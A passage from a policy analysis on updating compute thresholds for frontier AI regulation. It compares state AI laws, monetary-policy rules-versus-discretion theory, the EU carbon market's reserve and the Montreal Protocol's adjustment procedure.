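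SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, uses the same 10²⁶ threshold but gives the California Department of Technology only an advisory role. Each year the department must assess technical developments and recommend to the legislature whether to update the definition of a frontier model. Its first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. It must consider thresholds in other laws and standards, comments from industry and academics, and whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them.

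The California legislature decides whether to adopt a recommended change. An ordinary bill passed by the autumn normally takes effect the following January, so a recommendation made at the start of 2027 probably wouldn't change the threshold before January 2028. Lawmakers can act faster with an urgency bill, but it needs a two-thirds majority.

New York's RAISE Act also applies from 10²⁶ operations, and Illinois's SB 315 is similar. Both are due to take effect on 1 January 2027. New York has created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, but an agency with general power to administer a law normally can't replace a number the legislature chose. Probably only the legislature can change the threshold in either state, unless the statute expressly delegates that power.

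| Rule | Who may change the number | Evidence | Speed | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Commerce Department | None specified | Regularly, as needed | Revoked January 2025 |
| AI diffusion rule | Commerce Department; an exemption also follows the best open-weight model | Relative power of models, for the exemption | Exemption moves without a new rule | Withdrawn May 2025 |
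| SB 1047 | State agency, with a board's approval | Compute of dangerous models, federal thresholds, comments | Yearly from 2027 | Vetoed |
| SB 53 | Legislature, on an agency's advice | Technical developments, other thresholds, comments | Yearly advice, then a new law | In force |
| RAISE Act | Probably the legislature | Whatever lawmakers choose to consider | Time needed to pass a law | Takes effect January 2027 |
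| SB 315 | Probably the legislature | Whatever lawmakers choose to consider | Time needed to pass a law | Takes effect January 2027 |

None of these laws would lower its compute threshold automatically as training became more efficient. The state laws also use a developer's revenue to assign the heaviest duties, so the threshold matters less than it would in a cap. A cap would need a faster update procedure than SB 53's.

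### What survives a change of president

No federal training-compute threshold appears to be in effect in December 2026, so federal officials have none to revise. The Commerce Department could still set a new threshold for model weights under the broad export powers it used for the diffusion rule. It can also revise the performance limits in its controls on advanced AI chips. But those limits, like the 1998 act, apply to hardware and do not restrict how much computation a developer may use for a training run inside the United States.

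The supercomputer controls lasted longer because the President could change the threshold but not abolish the system. In January 2001 Clinton wanted to end controls on computer hardware for all but seven countries. He kept the controls because the 1998 act required them, and advised the next administration to seek the act's repeal. The House of Representatives rejected a repeal in May 2003 by 217 votes to 207, and the government was still using the procedure to set new thresholds 13 years later.

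Officials can quickly revise or abolish a number set by executive action. Executive Order 14110 and the diffusion rule gave officials more freedom to adapt than any state law in force, and both ended with a change of president. Governments that want a cap to outlast an election should require one by statute or treaty and let the review body change only the number.

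## Rules and discretion in monetary policy

Economists have argued for decades about whether a central bank should follow a fixed rule or use its judgement, and much of that argument also applies to a compute cap. Milton Friedman wanted the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, to let the money supply grow at a constant rate of roughly 3 to 5% a year, whatever the economy was doing. Monetary policy takes six to fifteen months to affect the economy, so officials who respond to current conditions tend to act too late and then overdo it. Friedman thought the exact rate mattered less than announcing one and keeping to it.

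A fixed schedule of cuts to a compute cap is the same kind of rule. Friedman's argument for such rules depends on officials' ignorance, so it would weaken if they learned to forecast better. Kydland and Prescott (1977) argued in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that even officials who know exactly what their decisions will do, and who want only what the public wants, can do worse than officials bound by a rule.

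### Why good intentions are not enough

Kydland and Prescott give the example of a flood plain. The government would rather nobody built there, but once people have houses on the plain, it is worth paying for dams and levees to protect them. People expect this, so they build, and the government ends up paying for flood protection even though it made the best decision available at each point. A law against building on the plain would have avoided the expense.

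Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, worked out the case of inflation. Inflation that people did not expect can be useful to a government, because it lowers unemployment for a while and reduces the real value of public debt. But inflation is also costly, whether people expect it or not. The loss in each period is

*z* = (*h*/2) × *π*² − *g* × (*π* − *π*ᵉ)

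where *π* is inflation, *π*ᵉ is the inflation people expected, *h* measures the cost of inflation and *g* the benefit of a surprise. (Barro and Gordon write *a* and *b* for *h* and *g*.)

People form their inflation expectations, *π*ᵉ, before the bank acts, so a bank with discretion treats them as fixed. The marginal cost of inflation is *hπ* and the marginal benefit is *g*, so the bank chooses *π* = *g*/*h*, where the two are equal. But people can do this calculation too, so they expect *g*/*h*. Inflation then surprises nobody, and the country gets the excess inflation, called the inflation bias, without the benefit.

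| | Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank bound to zero inflation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bank with discretion | *g*/*h* | *g*/*h* | *g*²/2*h* |
| Bank that breaks a trusted promise | 0 | *g*/*h* | −*g*²/2*h* |

The negative loss in the last row is a gain. Once a central bank has persuaded people to expect zero inflation, it does best in the short run by breaking that promise, so a promise alone is not enough.

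It may still keep its word to protect its reputation. In Barro and Gordon's example, people who catch the bank cheating expect *g*/*h* in the next period. If a gain next period is worth *q* times as much to the bank as the same gain now, the lowest inflation rate it can credibly promise is

(*g*/*h*) × (1 − *q*)/(1 + *q*)

With *q* at 0.9, that is about 5% of the inflation under discretion, and with *q* at 0.5 it is a third. Barro and Gordon expect *q* to be low in wartime. A government that feared losing an AI race would probably also care mostly about the present, so reputation would protect a cap least when pressure to loosen it was greatest.

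### The same trap at a cap review

Economists have since extended this reasoning to bank regulation and taxation, as Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* describes. The version for a compute cap below adapts the two models, and neither Kydland and Prescott nor Barro and Gordon proved it.

Suppose the parties have agreed on a target for effective compute. Let *x* be how far the cap exceeds that target, measured as a natural logarithm, so that *x* = 0 is on target and *x* = 0.7 allows about twice as much. Before each review, developers build data centres for the excess they expect, *x*ᵉ. Each unit costs *g* to build, and the training it makes possible is worth *g* plus a small profit. More capable models do harm of (*h*/2)*x*². Ignoring the small profit, the total loss is harm plus building costs minus the value of the training:

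(*h*/2) × *x*² + *g* × *x*ᵉ − *g* × *x* = (*h*/2) × *x*² − *g* × (*x* − *x*ᵉ)

This is the same equation as Barro and Gordon's. Before anyone builds, the best plan is *x* = 0, because the extra training barely repays its cost and also does harm. By the time of the review, the money for the data centres has been spent whatever the review body decides. The body therefore weighs the harm against the full value of the training and allows any excess up to *g*/*h*. Developers foresee this and build for *g*/*h*. The cap ends up looser than the parties planned, even though nobody has lied or made a mistake.

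Unlike a central bank, which gains by surprising people, a review body gains nothing from a cap looser than developers expected, because they would not have the chips to use it. The pressure on the review body comes entirely from what developers have already built, as in the flood plain example.

If *g*/*h* is 0.7, developers get about twice the target. The excess stays at that level if every review starts from the original target. If each review instead starts from the level the last one allowed, the doubling repeats, and after five reviews the cap is about 32 times the original target.

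The argument needs several assumptions, and some are doubtful. The review body must care about developers' gains, or answer to governments that do. Developers must invest before the body decides, and their chips must have no equally good alternative use. But developers could use them to serve customers or train several smaller models. If such uses recovered half the value, the excess would fall by half. The body must also consider the harm from a slightly looser cap tolerable. If it saw a serious risk of catastrophe just above the target, *h* would be very large and the body would hardly loosen the cap.

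If the body fixed each cap two years before it took effect, most developers would not yet have bought their chips, so the body would have to count the cost of buying them. But it would also have to forecast efficiency two years ahead. If it expected efficiency to grow threefold a year and it grew tenfold, the cap would be about 11 times too loose, which is worse than the bias in the example above.

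Economists disagree about how strong the inflation bias is. Benjamin Friedman and Kuttner (1996), in *A Price Target for U.S. Monetary Policy*, thought that events had made the theory much less persuasive, since most countries had reduced inflation without changing their monetary institutions. Rogoff (2021), in *Risks to Central-Bank Independence*, instead gives most of the credit to independent central banks, based on when different countries succeeded. Debelle and Fischer, in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be*, warn that a public that hates inflation may produce both an independent bank and low inflation. It is therefore reasonable to guard against the bias when designing a cap, but its size is unknown.

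### The Fed's money targets and the instability of velocity

Walter Heller, who had advised President Kennedy, made the best-known objection to Friedman's rule. In a debate with Friedman, quoted in Hetzel's *Contributions of Milton Friedman to Economics*, Heller said, "let's not lock the steering gear into place". The Fed's experience a decade later provided some evidence for Heller's side.

Since 1975, Congress had required the Fed to announce targets for money growth. In October 1979, with inflation on its way to about 15%, Fed chairman Paul Volcker persuaded his colleagues to make a serious effort to hit those targets (Kliesen and Wheelock 2020, *Managing a New Policy Framework*). The Fed had been keeping its main interest rate within a band 0.5 to 0.75 percentage points wide. It widened the band to four points so that it could control the quantity of money instead.

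Such a target works only if velocity is predictable. Velocity is the number of times the average dollar is spent in a year, and it links money to spending in the same way that training efficiency links FLOP to capability:

money × velocity = total spending

training FLOP × training efficiency = effective compute

In 1982 people began to hold more money as a precaution, and velocity fell sharply, according to *Changes in Monetary Policy and the Fight against Inflation*, a 1983 defence of the Fed. The same amount of money supported less spending, so a target that had looked moderate became severe in the middle of a recession. Lawrence Roos, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, treated the targets as sacrosanct, but Volcker let money grow faster. Kliesen and Wheelock date the end of the experiment to October 1982, though the 1983 defence calls it a myth that the Fed had abandoned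 its targets.

Velocity never became reliable again. The Congressional Research Service's *Monetary Aggregates* reports that studies linked the breakdown to financial institutions' efforts to get around federal regulation. A FLOP cap could likewise push developers towards whatever it does not count, making training efficiency less predictable.

Friedman and Kuttner think the Fed was sensible to give up the targets. They argue that rules tend to prepare officials for the disturbances of the recent past, because those are the ones drafters know about. A schedule that cut a cap to a third each year because efficiency used to triple would have this weakness. Rogoff makes the same point about Milton Friedman, who wanted to put constant money growth into the US constitution but did not foresee how changes in payment systems would upset the demand for money. A constitutional rule would have been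 very hard to remove.

However, 1979 to 1982 was not a clean test of a fixed rule. The Fed often missed its targets, and it never described its policy as monetarist, as Hetzel points out in *Monetary Policy in the Early 1980s*. Still, the targets seem to have done some good. Kliesen and Wheelock argue that Volcker used them to convince the public that the Fed would bring inflation down, and later dropped the procedure but kept the commitment to stable prices. Inflation did fall, but the effort to lower it brought two recessions.

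For a cap, this suggests committing firmly to a level of effective compute and less firmly to any particular number of FLOP. The Fed could also set its targets aside quietly. In the mid-1990s it still reported money ranges to Congress, because the law required it to, but paid them little attention. Governments that treated a schedule in a treaty that way would be breaking the treaty.

### Designs between a rule and a free hand

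A rule need not fix the number in advance. Taylor (1993), in *Discretion versus policy rules in practice*, proposed a formula that tells the central bank how to respond to what it observes:

*r* = *p* + 0.5*y* + 0.5(*p* − 2) + 2

Here *r* is the Fed's interest rate, *p* is inflation over the past year and *y* is the percentage by which national output exceeds its trend. With inflation at 2% and output on trend, the rate is 4%. If inflation rises to 4%, the rate rises to 7%, so the Fed raises interest rates by more than the rise in inflation. The formula closely matched what the Fed did from 1987 to 1992, apart from its response to the 1987 stock market crash. Taylor also cites a comparison of nine economic models, in which rules that responded directly to prices and output did better than those that responded to the money supply.

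A similar formula for a cap might be

next cap = current cap / (*G* × *X*ᵠ)

where *G* is the efficiency gain expected before the next review, *X* is the effective compute that the cap now permits divided by the target, and *φ* is a number from 0 to 1 written into the agreement. Suppose the experts expect a threefold gain and find that the cap already allows twice the target. With *φ* = 1 they correct the whole excess and divide the cap by 6. With *φ* = 0.5 they divide it by about 4.2, which makes sense if part of the measured excess is probably error. The experts would still estimate *G* and *X*, but they would have no say in how strictly to respond, and developers could not hope to win leniency by building early.

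Taylor did not want anyone to follow the formula mechanically. He suggested giving its result to the Fed's committee as one input among several. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the price of oil doubled and the interest rate given by the formula rose. But the price of oil for delivery a year later barely moved, so the inflation was likely to be temporary and raising rates would have been a mistake. A review body might face the same problem if leaked test questions made a model look more capable than it was. According to Clerc's *John Taylor and the Revival of the Rules-versus-Discretion Debate*, Taylor led a group of economists in 2016 who wanted a law requiring the Fed to choose a rule and justify any departure from it.

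Formulas also become outdated. Rogoff argues that Taylor's normal rate of 4% is now too high and that output should have at least twice the weight of inflation. Any sensible rule must allow such changes, but whoever can change the constants can also use that power to be lenient. The target, *φ* and the choice of capability tests in a compute cap would all need the same protection as the cap itself.

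Another solution keeps discretion but gives it to somebody stricter than the government. Rogoff showed in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (1985) that a country can gain by appointing a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the public does. If this banker adds an extra weight *e* to the cost of inflation, the bias in Barro and Gordon's model falls from *g*/*h* to *g*/(*h* + *e*). But such a banker does too little for employment after a large shock, so the ideal extra weight is large but finite.

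The parties to a cap could write the extra strictness into the review body's mandate. If they would choose the 75th percentile of estimated efficiency growth based on their own view of the risks, they could tell the body to use the 90th. On Ho's estimates, that would roughly halve next year's cap. Developers would have less reason to build in the hope of a generous review, but the body would be slow to relax the cap if defences against dangerous models improved.

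Debelle and Fischer think a central bank can be too independent. They compare how much output countries gave up for each percentage point they cut from inflation. In the early 1980s the figure was 1.83% of a year's GDP in the United States and 3.56% in Germany, whose central bank was famously strict and independent. They propose that elected officials set the goal and the bank choose how to meet it. Expert review of a cap divides the work the same way when governments themselves set the target for effective compute.

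Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) modifies Rogoff's design by letting the government dismiss the strict central banker, but only at some harm to itself. The government therefore tolerates ordinary disagreements. In an extreme shock, dismissal would be worth the harm, and the banker, knowing this, gives way to the government.

Under a cap with this feature, governments could overrule the review body by, for example, voting publicly and suspending their own largest training runs for six months. If the required sacrifice is too small, they will overrule the body at every review and the original bias will return. If it is too large, they will be unable to overrule an overly strict body in an emergency. Under MIRI's draft agreement, the United States or China can veto a change without giving anything up.

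Developers could also abuse the override. The more data centres they build in anticipation of a looser cap, the larger the losses from a strict decision, and with enough idle chips they could create the extreme shock that justifies an override. The agreement should therefore say that losses on these data centres do not count as grounds for one. It could also penalise only overrides that raise the cap. This is a milder commitment than a one-way review, which rules out increases altogether.

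### Where the comparison with central banks fails

A central bank sees its mistakes and can usually correct them. Statistics offices publish inflation figures every month, and the Fed brought inflation back down after letting it reach about 15%. A review body has a much rougher measure of effective compute, and if it sets a cap too loosely, it cannot reverse the training that the cap allowed. Governments can order the developer to delete the model, but that does not help once copies have spread or the model has done damage.

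This weakens the solutions that work by correction. A Taylor-style formula cuts the cap after *X* has risen above 1, by which time someone may have trained the dangerous model. Reputation also works only after the event, because developers learn that a body is lenient by watching it be lenient. In Barro and Gordon's loss function, a small excess is almost harmless, which may be wrong if a dangerous ability appears just above the target. If a cap is too strict, the next review can raise it and developers can train the model then. The delay does some harm, but it is usually easier to recover from. This difference is a stronger reason for a strict delegate and a safety margin set in advance than any in the monetary literature.

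A central bank also answers to one state, which can appoint a strict governor and change the law if the appointment goes badly. A compute cap might need the consent of both the United States and China. If each can veto any change, the more cautious government can stop the other from loosening the cap, which makes the trap described above matter less, but the less cautious government can also block any cut.

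The penalty for an override is also harder to set between states. A government that dismisses its central banker has to face voters and financial markets at home, whereas one that dislikes the penalty for overruling a review body can withdraw from the treaty. A penalty therefore cannot work if it is worse for the government than withdrawing.

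## The EU carbon market: a fixed decline meets a recession

The European Union has lowered its cap on industrial carbon emissions every year since 2013, by an amount fixed in law. The EU Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005, requires power stations, factories, airlines and shipping companies to hand in one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. The cap is the number of allowances issued each year. Governments auction some and give the rest away, and companies may trade allowances or save them for later years.

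### How the cap falls

EU law calls the yearly cut the linear reduction factor. Article 9 of the consolidated trading directive (European Union, 2024) sets it as a percentage of the average number of allowances member states issued per year from 2008 to 2012. The first factor, 1.74%, removed about 38 million allowances a year. The yearly cut stays the same size as the cap shrinks, until legislators change the factor.

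| Years | Factor | Law | Cap in the last year, relative to the 2008–2012 average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2020 | 1.74% | April 2009 | 82.6% |
| 2021–2023 | 2.2% | March 2018 | 76.0% |
| 2024–2027 | 4.3% | May 2023 | 58.8% |
| 2028–2030 | 4.4% | May 2023 | 45.6% |
| 2031–2035 | 3.7% | Proposed July 2026 | 27.1% |
| 2036–2040 | 1.7% | Proposed July 2026 | 18.6% |

The last column is measured from 2010, the middle of the reference period, and shows the effect of the factor alone. Legislators also made one-off cuts of 90 million allowances in 2024 and 27 million in 2026, and added allowances when they extended the system to shipping.

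A straight-line decline would work poorly for a compute cap because efficiency gains compound. A cap that fell each year by 10% of its starting value would halve in five years. If training efficiency tripled every year, the halved cap would allow about 120 times as much effective compute as the original cap did.

### Two billion spare allowances

Governments had set the number of allowances for 2008–2012 before the financial crisis. When the recession came, factories and power stations emitted less than the cap allowed and saved the allowances they didn't need. Companies added to the surplus by using about a billion cheap credits from projects that cut emissions abroad, and subsidies for renewable power further reduced demand for allowances. By the end of 2013 the surplus was about 2.1 billion allowances, roughly a year's supply. The price of an allowance fell from almost €30 in mid-2008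 to less than €5 for much of 2013.

The scheduled decline was far too small to absorb the surplus. Legislators adopted the 1.74% factor in April 2009, when the recession was already under way, but they based it on the allowances governments had planned before the crisis. Compared with holding the cap at its 2013 level, the decline removed a total of about 1.1 billion allowances from 2013 to 2020, only half the surplus.

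The European Commission's first remedy, proposed in 2012, was to hold back 900 million allowances from auction and sell them later in the decade. The European Parliament rejected the idea in April 2013 by 334 votes to 315, then accepted a revised version that July. The delay began in 2014, six years after the crisis. By itself, it changed only when companies could buy the allowances.

The Commission proposed a more lasting remedy on 22 January 2014: a Market Stability Reserve, which takes surplus allowances off the market. According to European Sources Online, legislators reached an informal deal in May 2015 and signed the law that October. They also agreed to put the 900 million delayed allowances into the reserve instead of selling them. The reserve started work on 1 January 2019, more than ten years after the shock and almost five years after the proposal.

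### Correction by formula

Each year the Commission counts the allowances in circulation, which are roughly those issued so far minus those that companies have used and those in the reserve. A formula then adjusts the auctions over the following twelve months:

- If more than 1,096 million are in circulation, the reserve takes in 24% of that number.
- Between 833 and 1,096 million, it takes in whatever exceeds 833 million.
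- Between 400 and 833 million, nothing changes.
- Below 400 million, it releases 100 million.

At 1,096 million, the first two rules produce the same withdrawal, about 263 million, so a small change in the count never makes it jump.

The count for 2025 was 1,023,494,202 allowances, according to The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market surplus triggers permit reduction, cutting auction volumes*. Subtracting 833 million leaves about 190.5 million, the withdrawal that Carbon Pulse's *EU’s Market Stability Reserve to withdraw another 190.5 mln allowances from ETS* (2026) reported for the year starting in September 2026. This subtraction set the amount, so nobody had to decide whether the market needed the withdrawal.

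The speed of correction depends heavily on the percentage. The 2015 law set it at 12%, and legislators doubled it in 2018, before the reserve opened. The 2023 revision kept the higher rate until the end of 2030, as Europex, the association of European energy exchanges, notes. If no new surplus arose, the 24% rule would bring 2.1 billion allowances down to 833 million in four years, compared with eight years at 12%.

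Since 2023 the EU has also cancelled allowances when the reserve holds too many. The EU had cancelled 3.2 billion by the end of 2024, according to The Brussels Times' *EU carbon market reform seeks to end invalidation of surplus emissions permits*. That is more than the 2013 surplus.

The pandemic was the reserve's first large test. Emissions fell again in 2020, and the allowance price dropped from about €25 to €15 in March but recovered by the summer. An evaluation summarised in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) found that the reserve had reduced the old surplus and softened the price shock. The Commission was judging its own policy, and traders expected stricter climate targets, which would have supported the price even without the reserve. Still, the reserve could absorb part of the new surplus without another law,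 while after 2008 legislators first had to devise a remedy.

The reserve's formula may also have helped raise the price before it withdrew any allowances. The price passed €20 in 2018, and the Commission's evaluation credits the reserve with convincing market participants that the EU was committed to the system.

### Has the schedule survived lobbying?

Legislators have kept the schedule for the years up to 2030 and changed its factor in two reforms, raising it both times. Between reforms, the cap fell every year without a vote. The 2018 law aimed to cut the covered emissions to 43% below their 2005 level by 2030, and the 2023 law raised that goal to 62%, according to the European Parliament's *EU Emissions Trading System and market stability reserve* (2026).

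This evidence is weaker than it looks. While companies had two billion spare allowances, a falling cap cost them little, so they had less reason to fight it. They also won concessions that didn't change the cap. According to the Commission, the system has raised over €270 billion since 2013 and handed out free allowances worth another €255 billion. With a limit on the size of each training run, regulators would have nothing similar to give away, so developers would probably direct more of their lobbying at the limit itself.

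Pressure on the carbon cap grew in 2026, after war pushed up energy prices. In March, EU leaders asked for a review by July to reduce swings in the carbon price and its effect on electricity costs. The Commission then proposed lower reduction factors from 2031, more years of free allowances and, from 2036, the use of international credits. CNA's *EU reforms carbon market under pressure from industry* (2026) links the changes to industry pressure.

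ICAP's *EU Commission publishes EU ETS review proposal* (2026) reports that the EU would issue its last new allowances around 2039 if the current factor continued, but would keep issuing them into the 2040s under the proposal. (ICAP is a forum for governments that run carbon markets.) The Commission argues that the slower decline still fits the EU's target of cutting net emissions by 90% by 2040, with credits from abroad covering part of the cut.

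As a fallback, the same proposal would require the Commission to report on the market for international credits by January 2033. If good credits were not available at a reasonable cost, the factor from 2036 would be 2.7% instead of 1.7%. Drafters of a compute schedule could likewise write two rates of decline into the agreement and state what evidence would justify switching between them, so that nobody had to negotiate a new rate when the evidence arrived.

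Expert analysis did not determine the proposed factors. The European Commission says that many of those it consulted wanted a lower factor to contain carbon prices, and it acknowledges that the cap it finally chose differs from the options in its own impact assessment. A new target can justify a new schedule, but choosing a path outside the assessed options suggests that politics strongly influenced the numbers.

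The Commission also proposed in April 2026 that the reserve stop cancelling allowances altogether. A deal reached on 20 October keeps cancellation but raises the level above which the reserve's holdings are cancelled from 400 million allowances to 700 million, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* (2026). Parliament approved the deal in November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions (Votemap's *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve*). The immediate loosening is small, because the extra 300 million would stay in the reserve until the number of allowances in circulation fell below 400 million or a sharp rise in the allowance price triggered a release.

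The July proposal goes further and would halve the withdrawal rate to 12% from 2028. It would also lower the trigger levels by 4% a year from 2029, because levels chosen for a large market become too generous in a small one. A formula can run without a vote, but its constants need revision, and each revision gives industry another opportunity to lobby. The 2015 law requires a review of the reserve within three years of its start and every five years after that. Each review must consider jobs and competitiveness, according to the European Parliament's *Union greenhouse gas emission trading scheme*.

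Governments and Parliament hope to agree on the July proposal by the end of March 2027. Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026) reports that a leaked compromise would protect industry from rising carbon costs, and that environmental groups object to its terms on free allowances and foreign credits.

### What a compute cap could borrow

Changing the EU carbon cap's schedule required a new law. This made the decline hard to stop, but it also made the cap hard to tighten after 2008, when it had become too loose. A fixed schedule for compute caps would have the same problem if training efficiency jumped.

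However, a slack compute cap would do a different kind of damage, because it would let developers train models more dangerous than the parties had agreed to allow. The carbon cap limits emissions directly, and a recession doesn't make a tonne of carbon dioxide more harmful. Even with the surplus, companies could not emit more over the years than the allowances and credits permitted. The slack mainly weakened their reason to invest in cleaner production.

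The EU could also correct much of the error afterwards. Companies had saved their spare allowances, and the reserve offset them by withholding new ones from auction. Governments can't undo a training run in this way, so a compute formula has to adjust the cap much sooner.

Some of the reserve's design would still be useful. Suppose a schedule divides the compute cap by three each year, and inspectors measure how much effective compute the new cap would allow. If that amount is no more than twice the target, the schedule runs as written. If it is higher, the formula cuts the cap further, until the amount is twice the target. The margin prevents small measurement errors from changing the cap, much as the reserve does nothing between 400 and 833 million allowances.

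If efficiency grew tenfold a year, developers would reach 20 times the target just before each cut, even with accurate measurement. But the excess would not accumulate as it does when the schedule is never corrected.

The main weakness of using a formula to adjust AI compute caps is the difficulty of accurate measurement. The Commission can count carbon allowances exactly because an official registry records each one. Estimates of training efficiency are far rougher, so the parties could still dispute them even if a formula determined how the cap should respond.

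The EU's calendar would also be too slow for compute caps. The EU publishes the count around the end of May and withdraws allowances from September to the following August, which is 8 to 20 months after the end of the year counted. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, it would grow 4.6-fold in 8 months and 46-fold in 20. Inspectors would need to measure efficiency every few months and apply the correction within weeks.

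The EU created and strengthened the reserve by majority vote, over the objections of some governments. A treaty that gave both the United States and China a veto would be harder to amend after a shock, so its drafters would do better to include the formula from the start.

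## The Montreal Protocol: a phase-out timetable revised by expert panels

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Cuts take effect on dates written into the treaty, and expert panels regularly assess whether governments should change those dates. The main targets were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators, aerosol cans and insulating foam. The first timetable required only a 50% cut in CFCs, but within five years governments had agreed to end almost all CFC use in developed countries by 1996.

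### The CFC timetable

The original *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, as published in the Official Journal of the European Communities (1988), based each country's limit on its own 1986 consumption. Countries had to freeze consumption at that level in July 1989, then cut it to 80% of that level in July 1993 and 50% in July 1998.

Governments met in London in June 1990 and replaced those cuts with deeper ones, reprinted in the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). They also promised a review in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating the reduction schedule". They accelerated it again in Copenhagen that November. The Copenhagen limits are still in the current text of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987).

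| CFC consumption allowed, as a share of 1986 | 1987 timetable | London, 1990 | Copenhagen, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 80% | 100% | 25% |
| 1995 | 80% | 50% | 25% |
| 1996 | 80% | 50% | 0 |
| 1997 | 80% | 15% | 0 |
| 1999 | 50% | 15% | 0 |
| 2000 onwards | 50% | 0 | 0 |

Under the first timetable, a developed country could have consumed a total of 7.35 times its 1986 amount between 1994 and 2005. The London version reduced that total to 2.45 times the 1986 amount, and the Copenhagen version reduced it to 0.5 times, apart from a few essential uses. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kg per person could delay each step by ten years.

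The London version also dropped the 20% cut due in July 1993, which allowed more CFCs for 18 months in exchange for much deeper cuts later. So the power to adjust the timetable can be used to loosen a limit as well as tighten it.

The 1987 text made the 50% cut harder to cancel than to deepen. Either change needed the support of two-thirds of the governments voting. To cancel the cut, those governments also had to account for at least two-thirds of the members' CFC consumption, but half was enough to deepen it. If governments could not agree, the cut went ahead. Under MIRI's draft AI agreement, deadlock would instead keep the old, higher cap.

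### How an assessment becomes a binding cut

The current text sets out the procedure in Articles 2 and 6:

1. At least every four years, governments assess the limits using scientific, environmental, technical and economic evidence. They convene expert panels at least a year beforehand, and the panels have a year to report.
2. The treaty's secretariat circulates any proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
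3. Governments try to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those present and voting can adopt the adjustment, provided that it has a majority among the developing countries voting and a majority among the other countries voting.
4. The United Nations notifies every member. Six months later the adjustment binds them all, including any that voted against it, unless the decision sets a different date. No parliament has to ratify it.

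One of the three panels studies the atmosphere, another studies the effects of ultraviolet light, and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) judges whether users have workable alternatives to each chemical.

In practice, governments have settled adjustments by consensus, but under the voting rule no single country can block one. A member also cannot exempt itself with a reservation. After four years as a member, a country may withdraw with a year's notice, but a new cut would usually take effect before it could leave.

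An AI treaty that used the double majority would need to define the two groups carefully. If one group contained only the United States and China, a majority of it would mean both of them, and each would have a veto again. The 1987 consumption rule, if applied to AI chips, would similarly let any country with more than half of the world's chips block a cut.

The procedure is also slow. The London adjustments took effect just over eight months after the vote, and the Copenhagen adjustments after ten, according to the *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. A later set, adopted on 7 December 1995, took effect on 5 August 1996 (United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996)). Including the six months of notice before each meeting, a change takes at least 14 months. In that time, training efficiency would rise 3.6-fold if it grew threefold a year, and almost 15-fold if it grew tenfold a year.

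Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, not an adjustment, and an amendment binds only the governments that ratify it. Governments agreed in October 2016 to add hydrofluorocarbons, greenhouse gases that had replaced CFCs, and the first limits applied from January 2019. A country that has not accepted the limits on a newly added chemical counts as a non-member for trade in that chemical. An AI treaty would face a similar restriction on adjustments if developers found a way to gain capability that a training cap did not cover, such as using far more computation to run a model. Its drafters would have to decide in advance which extensions of the cap count as adjustments.

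The Protocol limits the weight of each chemical multiplied by its ozone-depleting potential, a measure of how much damage it does compared with CFC-11. A tonne of CFC-113, for example, counts as 0.8 tonnes. Governments can revise these factors by the same vote as the limits. The factors closely resemble training efficiency, and drafters of a compute cap could fix a limit in effective compute and let governments update the efficiency factor. But chemists revise an ozone factor because they have measured a stable property more accurately, whereas training efficiency keeps changing after each measurement.

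### Who sits on the technology panel

TEAP has 18 to 22 members and is supported by specialist committees of about 20 people each. Its rules are in *Decision XXIV/8*, from the Ozone Secretariat of the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). Governments nominate the panel's members and jointly appoint them for up to four years at a time, aiming for about half to come from developing countries. In May 2026 the panel had 21 members, including four from the United States and two from China (TEAP, 2026).

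Members cannot be current representatives of a government, and they take no instructions from governments or companies, but they can work in the industries concerned. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Methyl Bromide TOC Members* includes a 2026 declaration by the president of a Philippine pest-control company that fumigates tobacco and grain. The EU's AI panel excludes anyone who works for an AI provider. People in the industry are often the first to know whether a substitute works, but they may also profit from what the experts conclude about it.

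TEAP manages this conflict mainly through disclosure. Members declare their jobs, shares, patents and research grants every year, and report changes within 30 days. They may keep commercial secrets, but must then stay out of all discussions on related topics. Neither a strong opinion nor a job that has ended counts as a conflict. If a panel member disputes a conflict, the others can exclude that person from a topic only by a three-quarters vote. With 21 members, that takes 15 of the other 20.

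The panel may not recommend policy or judge national plans. For example, it can report that farmers have an alternative to a pesticide, but governments decide when to ban the pesticide. In July 2026, governments discussed options for reorganising the panel and its committees, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations.

### Methyl bromide and pressure on the experts

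Farmers use the gas methyl bromide to kill pests in soil, and millers use it to fumigate buildings. Developed countries had to cut their consumption to 30% of its 1991 level by 2003 and to zero by 2005. But the treaty allows exemptions for "critical" uses, and these put the experts under far more pressure than the timetable did.

To obtain an exemption, a government must determine that losing the gas would seriously disrupt a market and that users have no technically and economically feasible alternative. The experts review only the second claim. CBS News reported that at the 2003 meeting in Nairobi, the United States also sought permission to increase production by nearly 30%. Governments could not agree there and held an extraordinary meeting in Montreal in March 2004 (Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *1st Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol (ExMOP-1)* (2004)).

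The compromise in Montreal capped production separately from use. American users could have about 8,940 tonnes of methyl bromide in 2005, but companies could produce or import only 7,659 tonnes and had to take the rest from stocks, according to figures in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Critical-use exemptions for methyl bromide for 2005*. The same meeting set up a working group to review how the methyl bromide committee, which advises TEAP, did its job (IISD).

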